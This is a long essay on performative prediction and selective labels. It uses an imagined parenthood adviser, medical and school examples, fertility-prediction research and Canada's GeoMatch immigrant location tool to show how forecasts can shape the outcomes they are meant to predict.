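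When a model distinguishes between types of people, steering can widen the difference between the types and make people of the same type more alike. The 2020 paper has a formula for two types with opposite prospects. Suppose that 70% of one type and 30% of the other would endorse a transition if everyone's forecast were 50%, and that each person's chance of endorsing it rises or falls by a fifth of a point for each point their forecast is above or below 50%. Retraining settles on forecasts of 75% and 25%, which are both correct. The model with the lowest error forecasts about 83% and 17%, while the actual shares are about 77% and 23%.

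Ordinary retraining would not lead developers to these exaggerated forecasts. If they started the first example at 1, the next forecasts would be 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65, falling back towards 0.60. They could, however, reach the optimal forecast by trying several versions of an adviser on real users and keeping the one with the lowest error. This is a reasonable way to test most prediction models, but here it would favour the version that steered people most effectively.

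The 2020 paper also proves that stable and optimal models are close together when the data are not very sensitive to the model. In the first example, its formula guarantees only that they are at most 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actual distance is 0.4. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that optimality is harder to confirm than stability. Developers can test for stability by refitting a model to the data it produced, but to confirm that it is optimal, they would have to know how every alternative would perform in use.

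### Two forecasts that both come true

In the first example only one forecast comes true, so developers can at least aim for it. Now suppose people respond only to whether a forecast is encouraging. 55% endorse the transition if the adviser tells them they will probably be glad, and 45% if it tells them they probably will not be.

An adviser that gives everyone a 55% chance of being glad is calibrated, and so is one that gives everyone 45%. Both forecasts are stable, because refitting either one to the data it produces leaves it unchanged. Both are also performatively optimal, because they have the same expected error, 0.2475, and no other forecast has a lower one. An accuracy check therefore cannot show which is preferable, even though 100 more people in every thousand are glad under the 55% forecast.

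The developers' final forecast depends on where they start. If an early survey leads them to start at 52%, the next round of reports moves the forecast to 55%, where it stays. If they start at 48%, it moves to 45%. A survey of 400 people has a margin of error of about five points either way, so chance alone could determine which forecast they end up with. Later surveys would not reveal the mistake, because their results would match whatever the adviser was already telling people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

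A calibrated forecast can even have the highest error of all the alternatives, when each is judged on the data that results from its use. Perdomo (2025) proves this in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, and the result also holds for multicalibration, a stricter standard under which forecasts must match frequencies within many subgroups as well as overall. The paper also proves that developers can always find multicalibrated forecasts efficiently, however people respond to them, provided that the forecasts may include some randomness and the outcomes stay within a fixed range. This second proof is a stronger answer to Morgenstern than the pencil argument because it allows sudden jumps in how people respond and comes with a method for finding the forecasts.

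Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of the people endorse a transition if the adviser gives them exactly a 50% chance of endorsing it, everyone does if it gives a higher chance, and nobody does if it gives a lower one. The 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated, with a squared error of 0.25. Any other forecast would have a lower error, because everyone would then have the outcome it called more likely. Only the 50% forecast leaves people's outcomes varied, so its high error is not obviously a fault.

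### What the 2026 results prove

Two papers from 2026 extend the theory to forecasts that have a strong influence. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that developers can always achieve a kind of stability if they keep their successive models and choose one at random for each forecast. The models must come from a no-regret method, meaning one whose average error approaches that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Under suitable conditions, retraining on all the reports collected so far is such a method.

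The random mixture is stable in the sense that no single model would have a lower average error on the data that the mixture produced. In the case where the forecast swings between 0 and 1, retraining on the full history brings it close to one half, and the mixture becomes optimal as well as stable. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond. It extends to several developers whose models influence the same people, and a similar result covers data that depend on every model used in the past. The latter matters for advice about parenthood because years of encouraging forecasts could gradually change what a whole society expects parenthood to be like.

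The guarantee is weak for outcomes that take years to appear, because developers might retrain the adviser only five times. For squared error with a single forecast, as in the first example, it implies that the mixture's error after ten rounds is within about 0.33 of the best alternative, which is more than the stable forecast's total error of 0.24. The margin falls to 0.06 after 100 rounds, but those would take 500 years at five years per round. Retraining can do much better than the guarantee, as it does in the example, and Farina and Perdomo mention separate work on methods that use fewer models.

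Farina and Perdomo also leave open whether the outcome is good. They note that stable solutions can have the highest possible error, and ask what conditions would make these solutions optimal. Their method also needs a result from every round, so it does not handle missing reports.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining preserves when a model's influence is strong. He splits the expected outcome into a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and the model's influence, which is proportional to its forecast. In the first example, the stable signal is 0.3 and the influence is 0.5 times the forecast, so retraining brings the forecast to 0.60, twice the stable signal.

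Hardt proves that even a very strong influence need not hide the signal if developers limit the size of the forecasts, for example through regularization, which here means adding a penalty for large forecasts. The forecasts can then still rank the options correctly, though the numbers can be wrong. In the first example, a penalty as heavy as the squared error would bring the forecast to 0.20, although 40% of the people who received it would endorse the transition. That forecast would be a poor answer for someone who wanted to know her chances, but it might be good enough for comparing careers.

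The ranking is reliable only if the forecasts influence every option equally. Suppose that, when the forecast is *t*, the share who endorse a move into nursing is 0.3 + 0.5*t*, while for teaching it is 0.4 + 0.2*t*. Teaching has the stronger stable signal (0.4 against 0.3), but with ordinary retraining of the model, the forecasts settle at 60% for nursing and 50% for teaching. Hardt allows for such differences and notes that the settled forecasts then need not rank the options in the same order as the stable signal.

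It is also unclear what the stable signal would be for a life transition. Hardt's example is the quality of a video, which exists whether or not a site recommends it. The 0.3 in the formula is the share of people who are glad after being told they have no chance of being glad, so it is not a neutral measure of how well parenthood suits them. Even someone who never consults an adviser has expectations, from her mother or from films.

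### Forecasts in schools and hospitals

The examples so far involve outcome performativity, the special case in which the forecast given to a person changes that person's own outcome. Kim and Perdomo introduced the term, using American schools as their main example. Many school districts use early warning systems to estimate each pupil's chance of graduating, and direct extra help to pupils with low estimates. A forecast can affect whether a pupil graduates, but not the test scores and other facts it was based on.

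If the help works, pupils with poor forecasts graduate and the forecasts look wrong. A district that judged the system only by its accuracy might then abandon it, even though it had helped those pupils. The forecasts would look most accurate if schools did nothing, or if teachers gave up on the pupils with the worst forecasts.

Kim and Perdomo propose a model that predicts the outcome under each possible forecast or decision. For Ruth, it would estimate her chance of being glad after an encouraging forecast and after a discouraging one. Whoever runs the adviser would still have to choose between accuracy and better outcomes, but could change that choice without retraining the model. Kim and Perdomo prove that developers can learn such a model from data in which the decisions were made at random. Their framework treats each person separately, so it leaves out crowding.

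An accurate medical forecast can do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only patients with a good predicted chance of survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

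Suppose that half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and that 40% of them and 60% of the others survive for six months when everyone gets radiotherapy. If the patients with fast-growing tumours don't get radiotherapy, their survival falls to 20%. Overall survival then drops from 50% to 40%, but the model gets better at distinguishing survivors from non-survivors. A common measure of this ability is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. It rises from 60% to 71% in this invented example.

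van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a whole class of models can cause harm while appearing to work well in this way, and their simulations produce such cases without extreme treatment effects. They did not observe real patients whom a model had harmed. The practice they have in mind is real, though. Doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients aggressively when they expect treatment to be futile.

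An improvement in this measure does not always indicate harm. The measure would also improve if the hospital had previously treated nobody, then began treating patients predicted to do well, and the treatment helped them. To interpret the change, an evaluator has to know what the hospital did before and whether the treatment works.

Checking calibration would expose the change in the hypothetical hospital, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction cannot have changed the outcomes, and was therefore useless for guiding treatment. But retraining the model on the new data would remove the warning. It would then correctly predict 20% survival, and doctors would have even more reason to withhold treatment. An adviser that discouraged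 single people from becoming parents could have a similar effect if friends and relatives used its forecast to decide whom to help.

### Whether expectations change later satisfaction

In the schools and the hypothetical hospital, the forecast affects the outcome through what other people do. A value forecast could also affect the outcome through the expectations of the person who receives it. These papers do not show how strong that effect is for a job, a move or parenthood. The theorists assume some response and work out its consequences, and the 0.5 in the first example is not based on a measurement. The British chatbot trial doesn't measure the effect either, because Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how satisfied people expected to be.

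Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Instead of helping Ruth, an encouraging forecast might raise her hopes so high that ordinary parenthood disappoints her. Suppose that disappointment dominates and the share who endorse is 0.9 − 0.5*t*. Retraining from 0.40 gives 0.70, 0.55 and 0.625, and settles at 0.60. The developers then see a 60% forecast and 60% of people glad, just as in the first example, even though encouragement now makes people less glad rather than more.

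A forecast might also change what people report without changing how they feel. Someone told that she would love living abroad may find it awkward to admit that she does not, particularly if the adviser that encouraged her is the one asking. The developers would then record an endorsement and use it in retraining like any other.

A convincing test would give different forecasts to otherwise similar people and follow them until they had lived with the change. It would also need evidence beyond their own reports of satisfaction, such as whether they stayed in the job or moved back. Without such evidence, it's reasonable to treat the self-fulfilling effect on satisfaction as plausible but of unknown size. The mathematical results describe what would follow from the effect if it exists.

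### Judging a forecast that produced the value

Suppose the adviser gives Ruth a 60% chance of being glad, and 60% of the people with this forecast are glad, some of them only because of the forecast. The forecast is correct in one sense, since a prediction can be true whatever caused the event, but its accuracy is little evidence that the adviser understands Ruth. Kehrenberg and colleagues trace the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that does something, such as making a promise. When a man promises to come to dinner and then comes, his words turn out true, but we don't credit him with predicting well. A self-fulfilling value forecast is partly like that promise, although Ruth, rather than the adviser who made it, has to keep it.

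Accuracy is still worth requiring because it limits what an adviser may tell people. If accuracy means calibration rather than the lowest squared error, the adviser in the first example may not tell everyone that they are certain to be glad when 20% will not be. But accuracy does not help an adviser choose between two equally well-calibrated forecasts.

Judging the forecasts by whether people endorse the transition afterwards would favour the 55% forecast over the 45% one, and most people would probably agree. But as the only standard, it would also favour a forecast of 1 in the first example, because 80% is more than 60%. It would justify a false promise whenever the promise made enough people happy. People may also endorse a transition because it replaced the values by which they would have rejected it, a weakness that Paul and Healy describe with their vampire example.

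Ruth wants to know whether she would be better off with a child than without one, and she cannot tell that from the fact that 60% of parents are glad they had one. If 75% of similar people without children are glad they have none, the comparison might favour staying childless. If most people in both groups are glad, the figures may mainly show that people come to terms with whatever life they have.

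This comparison is the hardest to make. Nobody lives both lives, so it has to rely on other people, and even a perfect experiment would give only group averages. Parents and people without children may also judge their lives by different values, so someone has to decide whether to use the values Ruth has now, those she would have as a parent, or those she would have without a child. The forecast can also change both of the lives being compared. If the adviser tells Ruth that she would love being a mother and she then decides against it, she may regret her choice more than if she had never asked.

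None of these standards is enough alone, but they can be combined. An adviser's forecasts should first be calibrated, so that they don't mislead anyone. Among calibrated forecasts, higher endorsement is a good reason to prefer one if the extra gladness comes from something Ruth would value both before and after the transition, such as being better prepared. It is a weaker reason if the forecast has only changed what she wants, and no reason if it has only changed how she answers a survey. To tell these cases apart, developers would need to know how the forecast affected her, which a yes-or-no report of endorsement doesn't show.

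The adviser could instead tell Ruth that 55% of people are glad after an encouraging forecast and 45% after a discouraging one. This seems more honest than choosing one of the figures for her, but people who hear both figures may respond differently from either group.

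## A parenthood adviser that hears only from parents

Retraining can correct a forecast when everyone makes the transition and reports on it afterwards. Parenthood doesn't meet that condition, because someone who follows advice against having a child, and stays childless, can never report whether she would have been glad to be a parent. No developer seems to have released an adviser that forecasts how people will value parenthood, so the adviser here is a model with invented percentages. Researchers have, however, tried to predict who will have a child, which is a simpler problem.

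### Predicting births instead of values

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition called Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands (PreFer). The 147 participants tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023, using only information from 2020 or earlier. Most used a survey covering health, values, relationships and plans for children, while a smaller group used government registers of about six million people.

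The organisers scored each model by F1, which combines the share of people the model picked who had a child with the share of new parents it picked. A perfect score is 1. The best survey model scored 0.76. Of the people it picked, 91% had a child, but it missed about a third of those who did. The best register model scored only 0.59, despite using far more data. A very simple model that used only people's stated intentions about having children scored 0.64, and most of the survey entries did not beat it.

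Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. Sivak and colleagues simulated the randomness in conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure, and estimated that this randomness alone would cap a survey model's score at between 0.86 and 0.94.

A model of this kind could estimate Ruth's chance of having a child by the age of 37, largely from her existing plans, but it couldn't estimate whether she would be glad she had one. If Ruth stays childless, developers can compare the estimated chance of a birth with what happened and use the result in retraining. They couldn't check a forecast of how she would feel about being a parent, because she would not have become one.

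PreFer also shows how missing outcomes distort data. Of 6,877 eligible survey members, only 1,382 had a known outcome, because so many had dropped out. Of those 1,382, 22% had a new child. When the researchers used the registers to fill in missing outcomes in the training data, the share there fell to 15%. The best survey model, refitted to the fuller data, scored 0.68 instead of 0.76. An adviser's developers could not fill in missing outcomes this way, because no government register records whether parents are glad they had children.

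### Choosing to try for a child

Ruth also can't simply choose to have a child. She can only choose to try, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"*. Many people who want children can't have them, and many who don't want children have them anyway. Gelman likens this to an intent-to-treat analysis, in which medical researchers compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it.

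On this view, Ruth should ask whether she would be glad to have tried. Suppose 80% of people like her who try have a child, and 70% of these parents are glad they tried, compared with 30% of those who try without success. Ruth's chance of being glad is then 62%, lower than the 70% for these parents because it also counts people who tried and failed. A survey of parents would leave those people out. It would also include parents who never made the choice Ruth is facing. Sivak and colleagues cite an estimate that 17% of Dutch births are unplanned.

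Like Dougherty and colleagues, Gelman thinks people can choose rationally by relying on others' experiences, especially those of similar older people who faced the same decision. He adds that anyone considering a second child has direct experience to draw on. But some of those older people chose not to have children, and they can only describe life without them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose from here on that everyone who tries for a child has one.

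### Selective labels

In machine learning, a label is the outcome a model is meant to predict. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed another crime if released. A model fitted to the released defendants therefore estimates the chance of a new crime among people judges chose to release, which may differ from the chance among all defendants.

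The developers want P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y for a person with recorded facts X. But the data give them P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that the decision allowed someone to observe the outcome. For Ruth's adviser, Y means that the person is glad to be a parent, and D = 1 means that the person became one.

Statisticians often correct for missing people by giving extra weight to similar people they did observe. If one person in five of a certain type becomes a parent, each of those parents' reports counts five times. This method has two requirements, and advice can undermine both. First, every type of person must have some chance of becoming a parent, since no weight can make up for having no reports. Second, parents must be no different, on average, from childless people with the same recorded facts.

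De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that when there is no outcome data for a type of person, developers should trust experts where they all agree. For example, if every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, developers would record the outcome the judges feared as though it had happened. The researchers tried this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The approach is sensible when agreement comes from expertise, but they leave the case of shared misconceptions to future work.

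The method could make matters worse with advice on parenthood. If an adviser talked everyone of a certain type out of having children, the developers would record all of them as people who would have regretted parenthood. The adviser's advice would then count as evidence that it was right.

### A discouraging error that nobody corrects

Suppose that 60% of the people in one group, perhaps single people in their late thirties, would endorse parenthood, but the adviser estimates 45%. The adviser recommends parenthood when its estimate is 50% or more, so it advises everyone in this group against it. If they all comply, none of them becomes a parent, so the developers get no new reports from this group to correct the estimate, however often they retrain the adviser. Reports from other groups might shift the estimate, but only by extrapolation, which could just as easily make it worse.

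An error that encourages parenthood corrects itself. If the true share of parents who are glad they had children were 45% and the estimate 60%, the adviser would recommend parenthood, the new parents' reports would come in at 45%, and the retrained adviser would stop recommending it. By then, 550 of every thousand new parents would not be glad they had children. A discouraging error can last indefinitely, so an adviser that began with mistakes in both directions would tend to keep the pessimistic ones.

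The first mistake could be bad luck. If the developers began with reports from 20 parents in a group where 60% are glad, the chance that fewer than ten of the 20 would be glad is about one in eight. If they refitted the model to a new sample of 20 in each round, the chance of at least one such result over five rounds would be about a half. The reports stop after the first such result, so later rounds can't correct the mistake.

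A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because there are no outcomes to check for this group. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a similar problem in a partly artificial version of the hotline data. A model fitted only to investigated calls did badly on calls that staff had confidently and correctly set aside, but testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal this.

Some people will become parents whatever anyone advises. In the PreFer survey, 12 of the 337 partnered women who did not expect another child (3.6%) had one within three years. Suppose that the original 45% estimate came from 400 reports, and that in each round, 36 of the 1,000 people the adviser discourages have a child anyway. If 60% of these parents are glad and the developers pool all the reports, the estimate passes 50% after six rounds, or 30 years at five years per round.

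Even this slow correction works only if the accidental parents are typical of the group. If only 45% of them were glad, perhaps because they had not wanted a child, their reports would seem to confirm the original mistake.

### Advice that reverses every round

People who go ahead against advice may also be unusually keen to become parents. Suppose that in another group, 20% become parents regardless of the advice, and 90% of them endorse parenthood. The other 80% do whatever the adviser recommends, and 35% of them would endorse parenthood if they became parents. The recorded facts don't show who belongs to which subgroup. The true endorsement rate for the whole group is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.46, or 46%.

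Suppose the adviser starts with the correct average, 46%. This is below the threshold, so it advises against parenthood. Only the determined fifth have children, and 90% of their reports are favourable. If the developers retrain on the latest cohort alone, the estimate jumps to 90% and the adviser recommends parenthood to everyone. Everyone then becomes a parent, 46% endorse it, and after the next retraining the adviser advises against parenthood again.

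Giving the parents' reports extra weight doesn't correct the estimate. If the developers count each of the determined parents five times to represent the whole group, the estimate is still 90%, because the missing people are different from the ones who reported.

Pooling the reports from every cohort reduces the swings. The table compares the two approaches with 100 people per round, both starting from 100 reports, of which 46 are favourable.

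| Round | Estimate from latest cohort | Advice | Estimate from all cohorts | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | Against | 46% | Against |
| 2 | 90% | For | 53% | For |
| 3 | 46% | Against | 50% | For |
| 4 | 90% | For | 49% | Against |
| 5 | 46% | Against | 51% | For |
| 6 | 90% | For | 50% | For |
| 7 | 46% | Against | 49% | Against |

The pooled estimate approaches 50% instead of 46%. When it is below 50%, the adviser discourages parenthood and only the determined parents report, which raises the estimate. Once it reaches 50%, the whole group reports, which lowers it again. If the developers had set the threshold at 60%, the estimate would have settled near 60%, so it reflects their rule more than the people in the group.

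The advice also goes wrong. An adviser with the true average would never recommend parenthood to this group, but the pooled adviser does in two rounds out of three. Each time it does, 80 of every 100 people have a child because of the advice, and 52 of those 80 are not glad they did.

Even the true average is not quite the right target, because advice makes a difference only to people who follow it, and their chance of being glad is 35%. Suppose the determined people made up 40% of the group instead of 20%, with everything else unchanged. The true average would be 57%, so an adviser that started with that estimate would recommend parenthood in every round, and every round of reports would confirm the estimate. There would be no reversals to make anyone suspicious, yet 65% of the people who had children because of the advice would not be glad.

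In the original version, the developers could work out the 35% if they recorded the advice and how many people received it. Of every 100 people advised to become parents, all do and 46 are glad. Of every 100 advised against it, 20 become parents and 18 are glad. The recommendation therefore accounts for 80 extra parents and 28 extra glad ones, or 35%. This assumes that the cohorts are otherwise alike, and that advice changes only who has a child and not how they feel about it afterwards. The calculation also requires the advice to vary. In the version with 40% determined people, the adviser always gives the same recommendation, so the developers would have nothing to compare unless they varied it on purpose.

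### A proof with two kinds of people

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (October 2026) prove that when outcomes are missing, retraining only on accepted cases can end as far as possible from the best model, even if the predictions have no effect on people. Their proof uses an example small enough to follow by hand.

The population has two kinds of people, numbered −1 (90%) and 1 (10%). Everyone has the good outcome, which for parenthood means that everyone would be glad to have a child, whatever the adviser told them.

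The model has one adjustable number, θ, which developers can set from 0 to some limit *B*. The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), turns θ into a forecast. People of kind 1 get a forecast of σ(θ) and people of kind −1 get σ(−θ). The two forecasts always add up to 100%. If θ is 0, both kinds get 50%. If θ is 3, kind 1 gets 95% and kind −1 gets 5%. The model accepts anyone with a forecast of at least 50%, which here means recommending parenthood to them.

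The best available setting is θ = 0, because raising one kind's forecast lowers the other's and kind −1 is nine times as numerous. We can show this by measuring error with logarithmic loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. The average error over the whole population is 0.9 ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^(−θ)). Its slope is σ(θ) − 0.1, which is at least 0.4 for every permitted θ, so the error is lowest at the bottom of the range.

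Now suppose the developers start with θ slightly above 0. The forecast for kind −1 is then slightly below 50%, so the model turns all of them down and nobody observes their outcomes. All the reports come from kind 1 and are favourable. The error on these reports is ln(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining selects *B*, the highest value allowed. This moves the model in one step to the opposite end of the range from the best setting, and it stays there because the next round of reports also comes only from kind 1.

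With a limit of 3, the developers would think they had done very well, because raising θ from 0 to 3 cuts the error from 0.69 to 0.05 among the people the model accepts. Across the whole population, the error rises from 0.69 to 2.75. Nine people in ten would hear that they had a 5% chance of being glad they became parents, though all of them would have been glad.

Valdrighi and colleagues chose an extreme case to prove that the maximum error is possible, and it doesn't show that such errors are common. The model is unusually rigid, since even its best setting predicts a 50% chance of being glad for people who are certain to be. If the developers could set a separate forecast for each kind, they would get kind 1 right and never learn anything about kind −1, much as with the single people in their late thirties. The result also depends heavily on the starting point. If the model starts at exactly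 0, everyone just meets the threshold, the developers see all the outcomes, and retraining doesn't change the model.

Even so, the example makes a result from the theory of performative prediction less reassuring. With complete data, retraining settles on a stable model as long as people don't react too strongly to the forecasts. In the example they don't react at all, and retraining still leads to the worst permitted setting.

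Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrained its model 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round and credit scores based on real data. The lender observed repayment only for the applicants it approved. The researchers' own method, which makes cautious assumptions about the missing outcomes, came closer to the model that full information would have produced than retraining on approved applicants did. They also tested an existing method that reuses data from earlier rounds, and it did almost the same as retraining on approved applicants alone. As with the pooled parenthood reports, adding more data selected in the same way did not solve the problem.

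### How childbearing already spreads between people

Ruth can learn about parenthood without an adviser by watching how her sister and colleagues get on with their children, and if she has a child, they can learn from watching her. This feedback loop has existed for as long as people have had siblings and friends.

It is difficult to measure whether one birth leads to another because people in the same circle tend to be alike. Hart and Cools (2019), in *Identifying interaction effects using random fertility shocks*, note that births tend to cluster in time among siblings, friends and colleagues, but that this does not prove influence. Friends may have chosen each other because they wanted similar lives, and colleagues may all be responding to the same pay rise.

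There is better evidence about colleagues from Italy. *Workplace Peer Effects in Fertility Decisions* (De Paola, Nisticò and Scoppa, 2025) uses a 2015 law that weakened job protection for new permanent employees at firms with more than 15 staff. Employees hired under the new rules had fewer children. The paper looks at people hired before the law, whose own contracts had not changed, and compares those who had many colleagues on the new contracts with those who had few. It defines colleagues as people of similar age and occupation at the same site.

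When the share of colleagues having a child rose by one percentage point, a worker's own chance of having a child the following year rose by 0.4 points, or about 10% of the average. Births among employees at the firm's other sites had no effect, so a firm-wide cause is unlikely. The result held in firms with steady staff numbers, and also when the researchers used colleagues' access to childcare, instead of their contracts, to isolate the effect. These checks make it less likely that the effect arose because working beside people with insecure jobs made the older employees anxious about their own.

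If this 0.4 applied to everyone in a workplace, a one-off rise of one point would add 0.4 points the next year, 0.16 the year after, and about 0.67 in total before fading. The real total is probably smaller, because the effect was positive only for first children and was weaker for women than for men, especially when the women's colleagues were also women. De Paola and colleagues suggest that women learn from one another how hard it can be to combine a career with motherhood. If so, whether people become parents depends partly on how parenthood goes for their colleagues, as well as on whether those colleagues have children.

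Twins test that idea more directly, because they make early parenthood harder and arrive more or less by chance. Hu, Huttunen and colleagues (2025) present preliminary results from Finland and the United States in *Family Peer Effects in Fertility*. In Finland, people whose sibling had twins at the first birth went on to have 0.058 fewer children on average, even though siblings usually have similar numbers of children. In American census records from the early twentieth century, the reduction was 0.12 among people who were still childless when their sister had twins. Seeing how hard twins were may have put them off, or a sister with twins may have needed fewer pregnancies to complete her family, which left fewer chances for siblings to have babies at the same time.

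Hart and Cools found less influence among about 170,000 Norwegians. They looked at cases where a sibling had a third child because of twins, or because the first two children were of the same sex. In most of their comparisons, this had no statistically significant effect on how many children the other sibling had, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. People may also learn less about parenthood from a sibling's third child than from the first. Overall, the evidence of influence is stronger for colleagues than for siblings.

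A shared adviser that developers kept retraining would combine many people's experience in a way that colleagues can't. In the earlier group, where 60% would be glad to be parents, if each person knew 20 parents, about one person in eight would know a set in which fewer than half were glad, and might be put off. If an adviser had reports from 200 parents, the chance that fewer than half were glad would be only about two in a thousand. For most people, then, the shared adviser would be a better source than their friends.

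When the shared adviser did make the mistake, though, it would affect every circle at once. A discouraged circle of friends can still see neighbours and cousins with happy children. If a single adviser discouraged all of them, there would be few such counterexamples and few reports to correct it. A larger survey wouldn't protect against this if the error came from a skewed sample rather than chance. A fixed threshold would also make the change more abrupt than any in the Italian data, since a small change in the estimate could reverse the advice to an entire group.

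Whatever the size of its survey, the adviser would have one advantage over a colleague who puts Ruth off parenthood over lunch. Nobody records the colleague's advice, but the adviser's developers could record what it recommended to each person, and then ask both the parents and those who stayed childless how things had turned out. They still would not know how the childless people would have felt as parents, but they would at least know how many reports were missing and what advice those people had received.

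## Location advice for skilled immigrants to Canada

Records on immigrants are more helpful than reports from parents, because people with similar backgrounds settle in many different places and pay tax wherever they work. In *Leveraging the Power of Place* (2020), Ferwerda, Adams-Cohen and colleagues used such records to design a decision helper for skilled immigrants to Canada. It advises people the government has already invited to apply for permanent residence, so it mainly affects where they settle, not whether they emigrate.

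These immigrants come through Express Entry, a system that awards points for factors such as education, work experience and language ability. Some already have a job offer, but most have to choose a place and start looking for work. After ten years, more than 80% of recent economic immigrants to Canada were still in the city where they first settled. Ferwerda and colleagues argue that many people choose Toronto or another famous city because they have heard of few alternatives.

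### From tax records to a recommendation

The researchers linked immigration files to tax returns for 203,290 people who arrived between 2012 and 2017. They divided Canada into 52 economic regions, leaving out Quebec, which selects its own immigrants, and fitted a separate model to the people who had settled in each region. Each model predicts a person's employment income in the first full calendar year after arrival from facts such as age, citizenship, education, intended occupation and earlier Canadian permits, along with the local unemployment rate. The models use boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In tests on people left out of the fitting, the models explained 54% of the variation in income, compared with 34% for a simpler linear model.

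Suppose Priya, an accountant in India, uses the tool. It runs her details through all 52 models to produce 52 predicted incomes. It then removes the regions she would find unacceptable, perhaps because she has ruled out small towns or very cold winters. It ranks the rest by predicted income and shows her either the top three or the whole list, and she is free to ignore the advice.

GeoMatch, the version that Canada's immigration department is testing, gives preferences a larger role. According to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Location matters*, people answer questions about how important earnings are to them and about their preferences for features such as climate, community size and public transport. GeoMatch then combines their answers with its earnings predictions. The lab, which developed GeoMatch with the department, says that a limited number of Express Entry candidates are invited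 by email. Minks and Shank (2025), in *Major changes announced in IRCC’s 2025-2026 Departmental Plan*, also reported that the department was testing it. The lab's description of the pilot includes no results.

### What the backtests found

The published estimates for Canada come from backtests, which apply a tool to past cases and calculate what might have happened if people had used it. Ferwerda and colleagues used data on 17,640 people who arrived in 2015 and 2016. About 78% had settled in four regions that together held 44% of the population outside Quebec, and 31% had chosen Toronto.

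Toronto ranked about 20th of the 52 regions for predicted income, on average, among people who settled there, so a typical newcomer could have expected to earn more in 19 other regions. The average ranks were 24th for the Vancouver area, 26th for Calgary and 28th for Edmonton. Across Canada the average was 26.5, the same as if people had chosen regions at random. Only a small share had chosen the region with their highest predicted income. Ferwerda and colleagues report average ranks rather than how many people could have earned substantially more elsewhere, and a rank of 20th could mean a loss of $500 or $20,000.

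To estimate the gain from advice, the researchers had to assume how people would respond. They assumed that the lowest earners would be most likely to follow a recommendation and the highest earners least likely, and that each follower would pick one of the top three regions at random. They used where similar immigrants had settled to infer which regions a person would accept.

If 10% of people followed the advice and each would accept only ten regions, the followers' predicted income rose by an average of C$10,600. Averaged over everyone, including those who ignored the advice, the gain was C$1,100, compared with an average income of C$49,900. If 15% followed it and each would accept 25 regions, the average gain was C$3,400 across everyone, or roughly C$22,700 per follower. The total gain tripled while compliance rose by only half, mostly because the tool had more regions to choose from.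 The results were similar when the researchers subtracted local rents from income.

The simulation's method of inferring preferences is somewhat circular. If Priya's compatriots went to Toronto because they knew of nowhere else, the simulation would treat Toronto as a place that people like her prefer.

### Whether followers would earn the predicted income

Compliance affects how many people benefit. The estimated gain for each person who follows the advice depends on the backtest's assumption that they would earn as much in the recommended region as similar people who chose it for themselves.

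Ferwerda and colleagues define the possible error as E[Y(a) | X, A = a] − E[Y(a) | X, A ≠ a], where Y(a) is the income a person would earn in region *a*, X is what the records contain about them, and A is the region they chose. Among people with the same records, this is the average income in the region of those who chose it, minus the average that those who went elsewhere would have earned there. It is positive if those who chose the region had some advantage that is not in the records.

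The advantage missing from the records could be general, such as motivation, or specific to one place, such as a job offer or a relative to stay with. Ferwerda and colleagues think general advantages are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the records contain so much about each person. They calculate that local advantages would have to be worth $11,000 to $22,700 a year to explain the whole gain on their own.

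That is a lot of money, but local advantages could plausibly account for much of it. About 88% of the people in the backtest had already held a Canadian work or study permit, so many may have "arrived" in a region where they already had a job. The model for that region may therefore predict what established accountants earn there, which is a poor guide for Priya if she would have to find work first. The developers could leave out people with job offers. This would have removed a large share of Express Entry immigrants in 2015 and 2016, but only about 10% of the candidates invited between 2017 and 2019 had an offer.

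Another problem is that the backtest uses the same predictions to choose the regions and to measure the gain. Suppose Priya would earn the same in ten regions, but the prediction for each is wrong by a random amount, typically about $5,000. The three highest predictions would be about $5,300 too high on average, and the backtest would count this error as a gain from moving. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrated it with simulated refugees for whom no placement method could improve on random assignment. The usual backtest still reported employment gains of around 60%.

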